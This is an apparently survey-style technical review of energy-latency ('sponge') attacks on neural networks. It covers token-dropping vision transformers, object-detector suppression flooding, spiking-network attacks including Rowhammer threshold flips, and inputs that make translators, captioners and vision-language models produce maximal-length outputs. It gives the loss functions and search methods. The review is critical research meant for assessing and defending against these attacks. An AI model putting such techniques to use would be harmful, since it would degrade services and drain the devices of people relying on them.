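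SlowFormer does this with a single square patch that covers as little as 2% of the image and works on any picture. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) gives SlowFormer's results on three token-dropping methods. Computation per image rose from 3.7 to 4.6 billion operations with A-ViT (24%), from 3.1 to 4.0 billion with ATS (29%) and from 2.25 to 3.2 billion with AdaViT (42%). The survey also lists success rates, which rank the methods in the opposite order, at 100% for A-ViT, 60% for ATS and 40% for AdaViT. The two sets of figures agree if the full transformer takes 4.6 billion operations and "success" means the share of the saving that the patch removes. By that measure, AdaViT lost the smallest share of its saving, but its computation increased the most because it had been saving the most.

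The patch also lowered accuracy by more than 76% in all three cases. DeSparsify, which alters each image separately, is harder to spot because it keeps the original label. Gu and colleagues report that it raised computation by 44 to 100%. The SlowFormer results are counts of operations, not power measurements, so the effect on a real device's battery is unknown.

### Flooding an object detector with boxes

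An attack on any of these networks can at most make it use all its layers and tokens. The limit is much higher for an object detector, where the amount of computation varies after the layers, in non-maximum suppression. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides this step into four tasks. The program discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest, calculates how much each pair overlaps, and deletes boxes that largely repeat a more confident one. The work of comparing pairs grows fastest with the number of boxes.

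Overlap between the boxes can also affect the number of comparisons. Many programs take the most confident box, compare it with all the others, delete the duplicates and repeat with the rest. If 1,000 boxes form ten tight clusters of 100, the program finishes in ten rounds with 5,490 comparisons. If no two boxes overlap, it deletes nothing and makes all 499,500 possible comparisons. The worst image for such a program therefore produces many confident boxes that are small and spread out.

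*Daedalus* (2019) had already shown how to produce boxes like these, by shrinking them until suppression could no longer remove them. It was designed to fill the output with false objects, and it worked even from printed posters. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2023) used the idea to increase processing time. They computed one alteration that adds phantom objects to any image while the detector still finds the real ones, so that the attack can go unnoticed for longer. *Beyond PhantomSponges*, by Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, changed how that attack treats box size to reduce overlap further, and increased suppression time by up to 550% on a small YOLOv5 model. (YOLO is the family of fast detectors that most of this work targets.) Chen and colleagues optimised each image separately, and made a single image take up to ten times as long to process on hardware for edge devices,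 the small computers in cameras, robots and cars.

### Do the detector attacks survive a change of set-up?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) conclude in the abstract of *Latency NMS Attacks* that these attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. They built a framework called EVADE to test whether attacks work in realistic deployments, and applied it to the four attacks just described, which are the four with public code. Gu and colleagues, who examine the study in detail, list 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms, 3 export formats and 3 collections of images.

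There is strong evidence that these attacks transfer poorly. An attack crafted for one YOLO model failed on other versions and even on other sizes of the same version, so the attacker must know exactly which model the victim runs. The reusable alterations of Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed on images from a different collection, even when both collections showed road scenes. Attacks still worked after the same model was converted to another file format, and Overload still worked after the model was reduced to 8-bit numbers.

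This contradicts the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, which lists Phantom Sponges among the attacks that transfer, but it agrees with *Overload*, which reports no transfer between YOLOv5 models, perhaps because these detectors mix features from several resolutions. *Overload* proposes crafting images on several models at once instead. An attack described by Gu and colleagues is a partial exception. It assembles images from components collected in advance, and it produced ghost objects on several detectors and on Google's commercial vision service without knowledge of the model. Gu and colleagues counted objects but reported no timings from a deployed device.

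Monteuuis and colleagues also concluded that the attacks do little harm when suppression runs on a GPU, because no attack could supply enough boxes to use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The detectors limit how many boxes reach suppression: YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, which gives about a tenth as many pairs to compare. On a CPU, the time could reach 2 seconds under attacks on YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second under attacks on YOLOv8.

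These hardware results are weaker evidence than the transfer results, because Monteuuis and colleagues did not time each attack on each platform. They instead timed suppression on artificial sets of boxes and worked out from the resulting curves what an attack could achieve, as Gu and colleagues explain. Timing suppression alone could also miss the delay from moving data between the GPU and the main processor, which *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) found adds to the bottleneck.

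EVADE also did not measure whether its most prominent defence saves any time. Lowering the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10 reduced the number reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. But that limit applies after suppression, when the time-consuming comparisons are already done. The study also covers only YOLO detectors. It leaves out DetStorm, a projected-light attack that reportedly caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds, because DetStorm's code was not public. Monteuuis and colleagues expect DetStorm to share the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, which is plausible but untested.

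Part of the disagreement is about how much delay counts as harm. *Can't Slow Me Down* describes a defence that raised a detector under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX, an edge computer with a GPU. At 13 frames per second, each frame takes about 77 milliseconds, which is too slow for a system that must keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera but within the strictest budget that EVADE used. Groundswell, the attack that multiplied candidate boxes by 188, took 41.4 milliseconds per image. This exceeds the 30-millisecond limit that its paper set for automated driving, but the detector found only 18% of the real objects in that setting. A stealthier setting kept 64% of them and took 24 milliseconds, within the limit.

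Gu and colleagues conclude that a reported slowdown factor applies to a specific combination of attack, model and configuration. The image resolution, the confidence threshold, the limit on boxes before suppression and the suppression program can each change the result, and the original papers did not state these settings. A tenfold slowdown on one edge device is good evidence that such slowdowns are possible, but weak evidence of how much an attack would slow a different detector in a car.

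Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, do not use suppression. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks the next stage in a driving system, the tracker, which matches each detected object to the objects seen in earlier frames. According to Gu and colleagues, the detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal while false objects accumulated in the tracker. A reusable alteration with changes of up to 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale slowed the whole pipeline by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47 with ByteTrack, a common tracker. No frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 steps and a different tracker, the factor reached 13.54 and every frame was late.

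## From 2022: spiking networks

The 2020 attacks on activation sparsity matter little on machines that can't skip zeros. Neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates some features of the brain, do almost no work for an inactive neuron. They run spiking neural networks (SNNs), in which neurons communicate by discrete pulses called spikes. Engineers want these chips for devices that must watch or listen all day on a small battery, such as security cameras, health monitors and keyword detectors. An attacker who makes the neurons spike more often reduces the energy saving that is the reason for using them.

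### How a spiking neuron works

Each spiking neuron stores a number called its membrane potential. At every time step the potential leaks, meaning that it shrinks by a fixed share, and then changes according to the spikes that have just arrived from other neurons. Once it passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and its potential drops again. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues give the update for neuron i at time step t as

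Vᵢ(t) = αVᵢ(t−1) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Oⱼ(t)

where V is the potential, α is the share that remains after the leak, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron j. Oⱼ(t) is 1 if neuron j has just spiked and 0 if it hasn't. If Vᵢ(t) exceeds the threshold γ, the neuron spikes and subtracts γ from its potential, which is the reset.

Suppose α is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the neuron has one incoming connection with a weight of 0.4. If a spike arrives at every step, the potential goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so the neuron spikes at the third step. If a spike arrives only at every fifth step, the potential leaks so much in between that it never gets above 0.98, and the neuron never spikes. A moderate increase in incoming spikes can therefore switch on a neuron that was silent, and its own spikes then travel on to the next layer. (Weights can also be negative, so some extra spikes silence neurons,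 and an attacker has to choose which ones to add.)

The network processes one input over many time steps. Its answer is usually the label whose output neuron spiked most often.

### What a spike costs

Much of this work takes Intel's research chip Loihi as its reference. *Ultra-low-power Image Classification on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023) describes how Loihi routes each spike to the cores that hold the receiving neurons, where it fans out to the individual connections. The work caused by one spike arriving over one connection is a synaptic operation, or SynOp. A neuron with 500 outgoing connections causes 500 SynOps each time it spikes and none while it is silent. The usual estimate of an SNN's energy use is therefore

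SynOps = Σ fₙ Sₙ

E = SynOps × e

where the sum runs over all neurons, fₙ is the fan-out of neuron n (its number of outgoing connections), Sₙ is the number of times it spikes while processing the input, and e is the chip's energy per SynOp. For the first version of Loihi, e is 23.6 picojoules, so a billion SynOps take 23.6 millijoules.

This estimate leaves out the chip's idle power and the energy for updating the neurons, which leak whether or not a spike arrives. Hunsberger and Eliasmith (2016), in *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware*, included the updates. Their CIFAR-10 image classifier performed 2.7 billion SynOps and 50 million neuron updates per second. They assumed that an update takes about three times as much energy as a SynOp. With those numbers, SynOps still account for about 95% of the total. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive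 Maintenance* (2025) reports a share of 86.3% for a network on Loihi that monitors machinery. Doubling that network's SynOps would raise its energy use by about 86%, not counting idle power.

Hunsberger and Eliasmith's results also show that energy use depends heavily on the spiking rate. In their network for handwritten digits, the average neuron spiked about 10 times per second, and they estimated that the network would use a sixth of the energy of an equivalent ordinary network on standard hardware. In their CIFAR-10 network, the average neuron spiked 148 times per second, and they estimated that it would use about a third more energy than the ordinary one. With shorter presentation times, the CIFAR-10 network would use less energy than the ordinary one. On standard hardware, SNNs are considerably less efficient than ordinary networks because they need a pass through the network for every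 time step.

### SpikeAttack

Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, who had attacked activation sparsity in 2020, moved on to spiking networks with two new co-authors in *Efficiency Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (2022). Their attack, SpikeAttack, starts from an ordinary image. The network receives the image through rate coding, which turns brightness into a frequency of spikes. A pixel at 80% of full brightness might spike in about 80 of 100 time steps, at random. The attacker adjusts the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice and looks for the change δ that maximises

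Σₜ Σᵢ Oᵢ(t) − λ · L_label(x + δ)

The double sum counts every spike in the network. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises a wrong label, as in the group's earlier attack.

On four benchmarks with images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SpikeAttack multiplied the number of spikes by 1.7 to 2.5, latency by 1.6 to 2.3 and energy by 1.4 to 2.2. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Spyridon Raptis and Haralampos-G. Stratigopoulos, 2026) reports that the attack left the network's label unchanged for more than about 95% of the images. Latency rose along with energy because, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain, an SNN spends most of its time fetching weights and membrane potentials from memory, and every spike requires more of these fetches.

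The group's 2020 attack had raised the energy use of ordinary image classifiers by only about 11% when it limited the change to the image. SNNs leave more room for an increase. An SNN produces the most spikes when every neuron spikes at every time step. In the vibration-monitoring network, the average neuron spikes in only about one step in ten, so the maximum is about ten times the normal number of spikes. SpikeAttack's factor of 2.5 is probably well below the maximum for the networks it targeted, since the attack also has to keep the label unchanged and hide the change to the input.

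An SNN's coding scheme probably also affects its exposure to these attacks. The network in *Ultra-low-power Image Classification on Neuromorphic Hardware* represents a value by the timing of a spike, and every neuron in a layer has spiked by a set moment. The number of spikes should therefore vary much less between inputs, which would leave SpikeAttack little room to increase it. This is an inference from the design, not a test result.

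### Lowering the threshold

An attacker can also make neurons spike more often by lowering their thresholds. Yang and colleagues published such an attack, EOS, in 2024. (The name stands for an energy-oriented attack on spiking networks, not a language model's end-of-sequence token.) EOS flips a few bits in the stored thresholds. For example, flipping the first bit of 192 (11000000 in binary) leaves 64. A neuron with its threshold lowered this way needs a third of the input to spike, so it spikes at least about three times as often on the same steady input.

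EOS flips the bits with Rowhammer. *BitHydra* (2025), which describes a bit-flip attack on language models, explains that Rowhammer accesses some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows change their values. The attacker must run code on the victim's machine but needs no physical access, and common error-correction schemes don't reliably prevent the flips. As with SkipSponge, the change then affects every input the network processes.

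Rowhammer works on DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer, but Loihi keeps a network's parameters in memory inside its cores. *Neuromorphic Computing for Content-based Image Retrieval* (Liu, Mahjoubfar and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason for the chip's efficiency. An attacker would probably have to corrupt the thresholds in the host computer's memory before the chip loads them. If the device loads its network only once, at start-up, the attacker has little time to do this.

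Changing thresholds can also change the network's answers. Nagarajan, Li and colleagues had earlier targeted thresholds for this reason, in attacks meant to reduce accuracy (*Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks*, 2022). An attacker who only wants to waste energy has to find thresholds that can be lowered without affecting the output.

### Attacks on event recordings

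Raptis and Stratigopoulos, at Sorbonne University, argue that photographs are the wrong test for these chips, which make most sense with sensors that produce spikes themselves. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when it becomes brighter or darker. A silicon cochlea does something similar for bands of sound frequency. A recording from such a sensor is a grid of zeros and ones, nearly all zeros, with one position for each pixel, direction of change and time step. *Energy-Aware Spike Budgeting for Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rate-coded images, by contrast, produce dense spikes.

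SpikeAttack does not carry over directly, because it relies on slight changes in brightness. In an event recording, an attacker can only add an event or delete one. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore measured the size of an alteration by the number of positions it flips. They assumed a white-box attacker and minimised a weighted sum of three terms:

L = w₁ Σ (T − Sₙ) + w₂ / z + w₃ Var(x₀ − x)

T is the number of time steps, so T − Sₙ is the number of steps in which neuron n stays silent. The first term falls to zero only if every neuron spikes at every step. In the second term, z is the number of spikes from the output neuron for the label that the network gave the original recording. The fraction shrinks as z grows, and a tiny constant added to z prevents division by zero. This term favours more spikes from that neuron throughout the search, even when the label is not about to change, because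 the winning label in these networks often has only a small lead. The third term is the variance of the difference between the original recording x₀ and the altered one x. In a sparse recording, this variance is roughly proportional to the number of flips, so the term discourages unnecessary ones.

A gradient search needs quantities that can change gradually, but a flip is all or nothing. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore gave every position an adjustable number for how strongly to flip it. The program rounds the result to zeros and ones before running the network, but ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient.

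This search produces a new alteration for each recording. The pair also designed a universal attack, a fixed mask that flips the same positions in every recording. To make it, they calculated how each position affects the first term for ten training recordings per label, averaged the results and selected the positions where a flip should add the most spikes. This takes about a minute on an Nvidia A100 GPU. They left out the term that protects the label because a flip that supports one recording's label undermines another's, so the effects cancel in the average.

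They trained three networks. The first reads handwritten digits from NMNIST, a set made by moving an event camera over still images. The second recognises spoken digits from SHD, a set of audio recordings converted to events by a software model of the cochlea. The third recognises 11 hand gestures from DVS Gesture, a set recorded directly with an event camera. The gesture recordings last 1.45 seconds and have 47.5 million positions each, compared with 693,600 for NMNIST and 175,000 for SHD.

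| Result on the full test set | NMNIST | SHD | DVS Gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to each recording: spikes | 1.87× | 1.80× | 2.46× |
| Tailored: SynOps | 1.50× | 1.61× | 2.60× |
| Tailored: predictions kept | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Tailored: positions flipped | 5,494 | 2,167 | 54,569 |
| Universal mask: spikes | 1.39× | 1.33× | 1.05× |
| Universal mask: SynOps | 1.19× | 1.24× | 1.09× |
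| Universal mask: predictions kept | 91% | 73% | 89% |
| Universal mask: positions flipped | 2,936 | 304 | 30,465 |

The tailored attack did about as well on sparse events as SpikeAttack had on photographs, and it reduced accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on NMNIST, 0.09 on SHD and 1.5 on DVS Gesture. On NMNIST and SHD, SynOps rose much less than spikes did, probably because the search counts every spike equally, while the energy formula multiplies each spike by the neuron's fan-out. Weighting the first term by fan-out might waste more energy for the same number of flips.

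Raptis and Stratigopoulos stress that the attack changes at most about 1.2% of positions in any set. But most positions hold zeros, so the number of events in an ordinary recording is a better baseline. If an NMNIST recording had events in 1% of its positions, about 6,900, adding 5,494 more would raise the count by 79%, and a simple counter at the sensor might detect the increase.

They also report that the attack doesn't delay the answer. The network's final label first took the lead 31.7 time steps earlier than usual on NMNIST (out of 300), 26.4 earlier on SHD (out of 250) and 5.7 later on DVS Gesture (out of 1,450), though it could lose the lead again before the end. Counting time steps is a less reliable way to measure delay on a real chip, because a step with more spikes may take longer to process. SpikeAttack, with a similar increase in spikes, raised latency by at least 60%.

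### The cost of tailoring and the weakness of the mask

Finding the best alteration took an average of 1.1 seconds for a spoken digit, 4.6 seconds for a written one and 241 seconds for a gesture on an A100 GPU. Raptis and Stratigopoulos acknowledge that an attacker could hardly do this for a camera whose network answers tens or hundreds of times per second, and they treat the tailored attack as an upper bound. Even if the GPU drew only 100 watts, altering a gesture would take about 24,000 joules, while the victim would waste an estimated 0.013 joules. An attacker with cheap mains power might accept that ratio, but would still need a way to insert the altered recording between the sensor and the chip every time.

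The universal mask avoids the speed problem because it takes microseconds at most to apply. Raptis and Stratigopoulos consider it the more realistic threat, and say that no earlier universal attack had targeted the layers of any kind of network. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues had tried to increase the work in an object detector's layers with one reusable alteration. When that failed, they targeted the detector's processing of boxes instead.

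The mask's effect is small, though. Raptis and Stratigopoulos write that it delivers 43 to 74% of the tailored attack's increase in spikes, but they divide the factor by which the mask multiplies the spike count by the tailored attack's factor. On DVS Gesture they divide 1.05 by 2.46 to get 43%, and a mask that did nothing would get 41%. Counting only the spikes that each attack added, the mask achieved 45% of the tailored attack's increase on NMNIST, 41% on SHD and 3% on DVS Gesture.

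The mask is also easier to notice, because it lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on NMNIST, 10.35 on SHD and 5.6 on DVS Gesture. On SHD, the spoken-digit dataset, it changed more than a quarter of the network's predictions, though many of these had already been wrong. The two researchers did not compare the mask with an equal number of random flips. Almost any set of added events might produce some extra spikes in such sparse recordings, so it's unclear how much the calculation of the mask contributes. They tested both attacks only on the networks they had made them for, so it's also unclear whether a mask would transfer to a network with unknown weights.

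Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest several ways to apply the mask: stuck pixels, a fixed light in the camera's view, a constant sound near a silicon cochlea, or tampered sensor software. Gu and colleagues point out that no one has demonstrated any of these. The light and the stuck pixels look difficult to use. An event camera responds to changes in brightness, so a light would have to flicker. The gesture mask contains on average 21 flips per time step, with no restriction on their positions, and the light would have to reproduce this pattern on the right pixels and in step with the start of each recording. A stuck pixel keeps firing in one place. An attacker could probably compute a mask under these constraints, but with fewer positions available, the mask might add fewer spikes.

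Tampered software could apply the mask exactly as computed. But an attacker who controls the sensor's software can probably drain the battery faster in other ways, such as by preventing the device from sleeping. The mask would mainly help hide the drain.

### What it does to a battery

Raptis and Stratigopoulos converted their SynOp counts to energy at 23.6 picojoules each. An ordinary gesture takes 8.98 millijoules, a tailored one 22.22 and a masked one 9.79. The mask therefore adds 808 microjoules per inference. At one inference per second, that is about 70 joules a day, or 25.5 kilojoules (7 watt-hours) a year.

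A common coin cell, the CR2032, holds roughly 0.68 watt-hours, or 2,430 joules. The network's ordinary SynOps use 776 joules a day, which would drain the cell in 3.1 days. The mask adds 70 joules a day, which would take about five weeks to drain the cell on its own and would shorten the 3.1 days to 2.9. The tailored attack, if anyone could deliver it continuously, would cut the battery life to about 1.3 days. A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, so the mask's extra energy would use about half a charge over a year.

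Idle power makes the mask's share even smaller. Liu and colleagues measured a Loihi chip running an image network and found that it drew about 1 watt, most of it static power, which the chip uses whether or not any neuron spikes. Running the network for eight times as many time steps took only four times as much energy, because part of the energy per inference was constant. *Neuromorphic on-chip reservoir computing with spiking neural network architectures* (2024) reports 0.25 watts for a small network on the newer Loihi 2, of which 0.15 watts was static. *Spiking Neural Network on Neuromorphic Hardware for Energy-Efficient Unidimensional SLAM* (2019) suggests that a customised Loihi system could reduce idle power to 0.031 watts.

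Adding these idle figures to the gesture network's estimated energy, at one inference per second, gives a rough idea of the total effect.

| Idle power | Ordinary total | Increase from the mask | Increase from the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 9 milliwatts | 9% | 147% |
| 31 milliwatts | 40 milliwatts | 2% | 33% |
| 150 milliwatts | 159 milliwatts | 0.5% | 8% |

A chip that idles at 150 milliwatts would drain the coin cell in four and a half hours from idling alone, so the device would need a larger battery. The mask matters most on a chip with low idle power that runs many inferences per second. At 100 inferences per second and 31 milliwatts of idle power, it would add almost 9% to the chip's power use, close to its maximum for this network.

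The table combines figures from different chips and networks, so it can't replace a measurement. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) separates security studies that rely on simulation from those that test fabricated chips, and the energy figures for the gesture network belong with the simulations. Raptis and Stratigopoulos acknowledge that they ignored static power and neuron updates, and they plan to measure energy directly on Loihi. They should be able to do this, since they have already demonstrated attacks on a network's accuracy on a Loihi chip.

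## From 2022: longer outputs in translation, captioning and vision-language services

Lost zeros, missed exits and extra spikes all add work to a computation that has a fixed maximum. A model that writes text runs its decoder once for each output token, so a 60-token caption takes 60 passes. Long translations produced the largest results of Shumailov and colleagues in 2020, but their search measured total energy or time rather than output length. From 2022, researchers wrote attack objectives designed to increase the number of passes. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list four such attacks, on translation, image captioning, speech recognition and vision-language models.

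### One edit to a sentence

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, first looked up the output caps of 1,455 public translation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Of the 1,400 configuration files they found with a cap, 97.86% set it between 500 and 600 tokens. Ordinary translations are much shorter. In a collection of United Nations documents, the median Russian translation of a Chinese passage had a length of 42, and the longest had 180. Chen and colleagues argue that low caps are impractical because they would cut off real translations. A cap of 42 would cut off half of the Russian translations, but if they counted length in the same tokens as the models, a cap of 200 would cut off none.

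Their attack changes one to three characters or words in a normal sentence. It tries to lower

f(x) = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ(EOS) + pᵢ(oᵢ))

where n is the length of the output, pᵢ(EOS) is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at step i, and pᵢ(oᵢ) is the probability of the token that the model actually wrote there. Lowering the first term delays the ending. The second term matters because each token depends on those before it. If the model keeps writing the same words, it will probably come to the same ending.

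The model represents each input token as a list of numbers, so although words can't change gradually, the gradient can show how strongly each token's list affects f. The program picks the most influential token, tries many changes to it, and keeps the one that produces the longest output. It can insert a letter or digit, or substitute another token from the vocabulary or a word that preserves the sentence's grammatical structure. Searching for a single change takes about 7 to 39 seconds.

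Chen and colleagues tested three translators on 1,000 sentences each. A single change raised latency on a CPU by the following amounts.

| Translator and output cap | Character inserted | Token replaced | Word replaced, structure kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP, 512 tokens | 765% | 3,154% | 147% |
| AllenAI, 200 tokens | 27% | 49% | 86% |
| T5, 200 tokens | 191% | 352% | 86% |

The abstract gives the range as 85% to 3,153%, but two of the results for AllenAI's model are below 85%. The largest increases come from the model with the highest cap. On T5, changing three tokens had no more effect than changing two, which suggests that the outputs had already reached the cap. The cap isn't the only factor, since AllenAI's model had the same cap as T5 and slowed down much less.

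On a Samsung phone running T5, 300 translations of one altered sentence used 30% of the battery, against less than 1% for the original. This difference is hard to reconcile with the other results, because the sentence has 29 words and an output of 200 tokens would probably be less than ten times as long as a proper translation. The phone may have run the model with a higher cap on output length. The test also covered only one sentence, and whole percentage points are a coarse measure of battery use.

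*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to nine models, including one that writes code, and added a black-box version that finds the influential words without gradients. Changing one character or token raised average latency by between 325% and 3,244%. The paper also surveyed the output caps of 20,543 public text generators and found a wider range than among translators. GPT-2, the most downloaded, had a default of 50 tokens, while StableBeluga-7B had 4,096.

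### Captions that don't end

Chen, who led *NMTSloth*, also led a similar attack on image captioners, *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022). The attack altered images slightly to lower the scores of both the end-of-sequence token and the tokens that the captioner was already writing.

On four captioners, the attack increased the number of decoder passes by up to 483.86%, to 5.8 times normal. The abstract reports this figure as an increase in latency, but the measured latency of the captioner with the largest increase in passes rose by 199% on a CPU and 290% on a GPU, and no captioner slowed by more than about 300%. Latency may have risen less than the number of passes because a captioner processes the image only once, however long the caption. If that step normally took 40% of the time on the GPU, a caption 5.8 times as long would take 3.9 times as long to produce, which matches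 the measurement.

The factor of 5.8 also reflects the 60-token cap on output, which the researchers chose because the longest caption in the training data had 53 tokens. If captions of at most 60 tokens were 5.8 times the ordinary length, ordinary captions averaged no more than about 10 tokens. The attack may have had little room to make captions any longer.

Users would probably notice the attack from the captions, because BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written captions, fell by 69 to 100%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their images worked on other captioners.

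### Verbose images

Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, which can describe the image or answer questions about it. They usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same image can lead to different answers. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, point out that this makes it hard to push down the specific tokens of one answer, as the captioning attack did. They combined three losses that do not depend on a particular answer:

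L₁ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(EOS)

L₂ = Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ U)

L₃ = −‖[g₁; g₂; … ; g_N]‖∗

N is the number of tokens in the answer. The attack minimises all three losses, and lowering L₁ makes the end-of-sequence token less likely at every step.

In L₂, pᵢ is the model's probability distribution over all tokens at step i, and U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. Minimising L₂ makes the model less certain about every token, so its answer departs from the usual description. It also makes the answer less likely to end. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, U would give the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.002%.

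L₃ rewards variety across the answer by favouring a larger nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The matrix is made up of the lists gᵢ, each holding the internal activations for token i. The nuclear norm stands in for the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent lists, which is too hard to optimise directly. Two identical lists with Euclidean length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2.

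Gao and colleagues adjusted the weights of the losses during the search so that none dominated. BLIP-2 normally wrote about 9 tokens. L₁ alone raised the average to 119, L₂ to 140 and L₃ to 104, so making the model unsure of its next word (L₂) lengthened outputs more than directly suppressing the ending (L₁). Using all three losses together raised the average to 227.

The perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value could change, was 8 steps on the 255-step scale, or about 3%. BLIP-2's answers averaged 92 tokens with a budget of 2 steps and 287 tokens with a budget of 32. Changes that people would struggle to see can therefore produce most of the effect.

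The main experiment used 1,000 photographs each from MS-COCO and ImageNet, and ran on an Nvidia A100 GPU with output capped at 512 tokens. The search ran for 1,000 steps per image. The table below gives the averages for MS-COCO, and its last column is for images crafted on one of the other three models.

| Model | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, attacked | Latency, ordinary to attacked | Tokens, crafted on another model |
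|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 0.21 to 5.13 s | 15 |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 0.39 to 7.97 s | 36 to 141 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.97 to 6.15 s | 92 to 109 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 10.39 to 67.14 s | 229 to 297 |

In the paper's headline figures, outputs became 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. Each figure is the average output length under attack across the four models, divided by the average ordinary length. For single models on MS-COCO, the factor ranges from 2.2 for InstructBLIP to 32 for BLIP. MiniGPT-4's factor is only 7.1, but it has the largest absolute delay, almost a minute per image.

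Within each model, energy rose roughly in line with output length. Going by the averages, an extra token took about 1.4 joules on BLIP-2, 2.1 on InstructBLIP and 6.5 on MiniGPT-4. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same language model, Vicuna-7B, so the difference between them must come from another part of the set-up.

Most answers were either long or short, with few in between. Some images failed to lengthen the answer. Others were so hard for InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 to interpret that the model output a short apology instead of a description. When the attack worked, the answers mentioned many objects that weren't in the picture. The share of such objects among those mentioned rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4.

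The same method also lengthened short answers to questions about photographs. Under attack, BLIP-2's answers grew from about 6 tokens to 272, and its latency rose from 0.44 to 11.49 seconds. An attack could therefore disrupt a service built for quick one-line answers more than one that writes long descriptions.

### Transfer to unseen models

The last column of the table shows stronger transfer than most results in this field. Images crafted on other models made MiniGPT-4 write 5 to 6.6 times its usual length, not far below the white-box factor of 7.1. The effect on BLIP was small.

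The entry for BLIP uses only the images crafted on BLIP-2, because the paper's other two results for BLIP look mislabelled. One gives a latency of 10.23 seconds for 48.5 tokens, which closely matches MiniGPT-4's figures on ordinary photographs, while BLIP wrote 319 tokens in half that time.

Transfer may have worked well because BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of image encoder, so an alteration that disturbs one is likely to disturb the others. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer among four less closely related models: BLIP, GIT, Florence and a small version of Flamingo. Verbose images crafted on the other models changed the length of the target's captions by between −7% and +18%. On some of the models, random noise did at least as well. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a service uses can't rely on transfer.

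Crafting an image also takes a lot of time and energy. Gao and colleagues measured 442 seconds and about 67,000 joules for one image against BLIP-2. Each use of that image wastes about 304 joules, so the attacker must send it about 220 times before the victim wastes more energy than the attacker spent crafting it. Gao and colleagues suggest sending many copies at once, but a service could recognise exact copies and return a stored answer.

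Later attacks changed other parts of the method. LingoLoop (2025) does the opposite of L₃ and restricts the variety of the model's internal states, so that the model repeats itself in a loop. It also takes account of each word's part of speech, because models are more likely to stop after some parts of speech than others. Verbose-text induction first searches for a text prompt that makes the language model long-winded, then alters the image so that its encoding resembles that prompt. VidDoS (2026) attacks video models with a universal patch, which removes the need to compute a new perturbation for each input, the main obstacle to using verbose images on a live video stream.

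### Searching without gradients

Wang and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker, who can't calculate a gradient but can estimate one by trial. The attacker's program adds a small amount of random noise to the image, subtracts the same noise from the original, and compares the lengths of the two captions. It then moves the image slightly in the direction that gave the longer caption. One comparison gives little information about thousands of pixels, so the program averages several before each move and repeats the process many times.

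Caption length alone is a poor guide for this search because most small changes leave it the same. Wang and colleagues therefore added two quantities that change smoothly. One is the probability of the end-of-sequence token, with most of the weight on the last few positions. The other measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

The search makes 500 moves and compares 5 pairs of images per move, or about 5,000 queries for each image. The table shows how much this lengthened captions on MS-COCO, alongside results for two versions of the verbose-image attack that the same researchers ran for comparison.

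| Model | Gradient-free search | Verbose images, white-box | Verbose images, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 128% | 122% | −3% |
| BLIP | 72% | 125% | −7% |
| GIT | 76% | 100% | +8% |
| Florence | 52% | 20% | −3% |

Latency rose by 42 to 106% in these tests, with a worst case of 115% for GIT on ImageNet. Three larger models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4, produced captions of MS-COCO images that were 47 to 79% longer. The captions stayed closer to the originals than in the white-box attacks, though their BLEU scores still fell by 21 to 38%.

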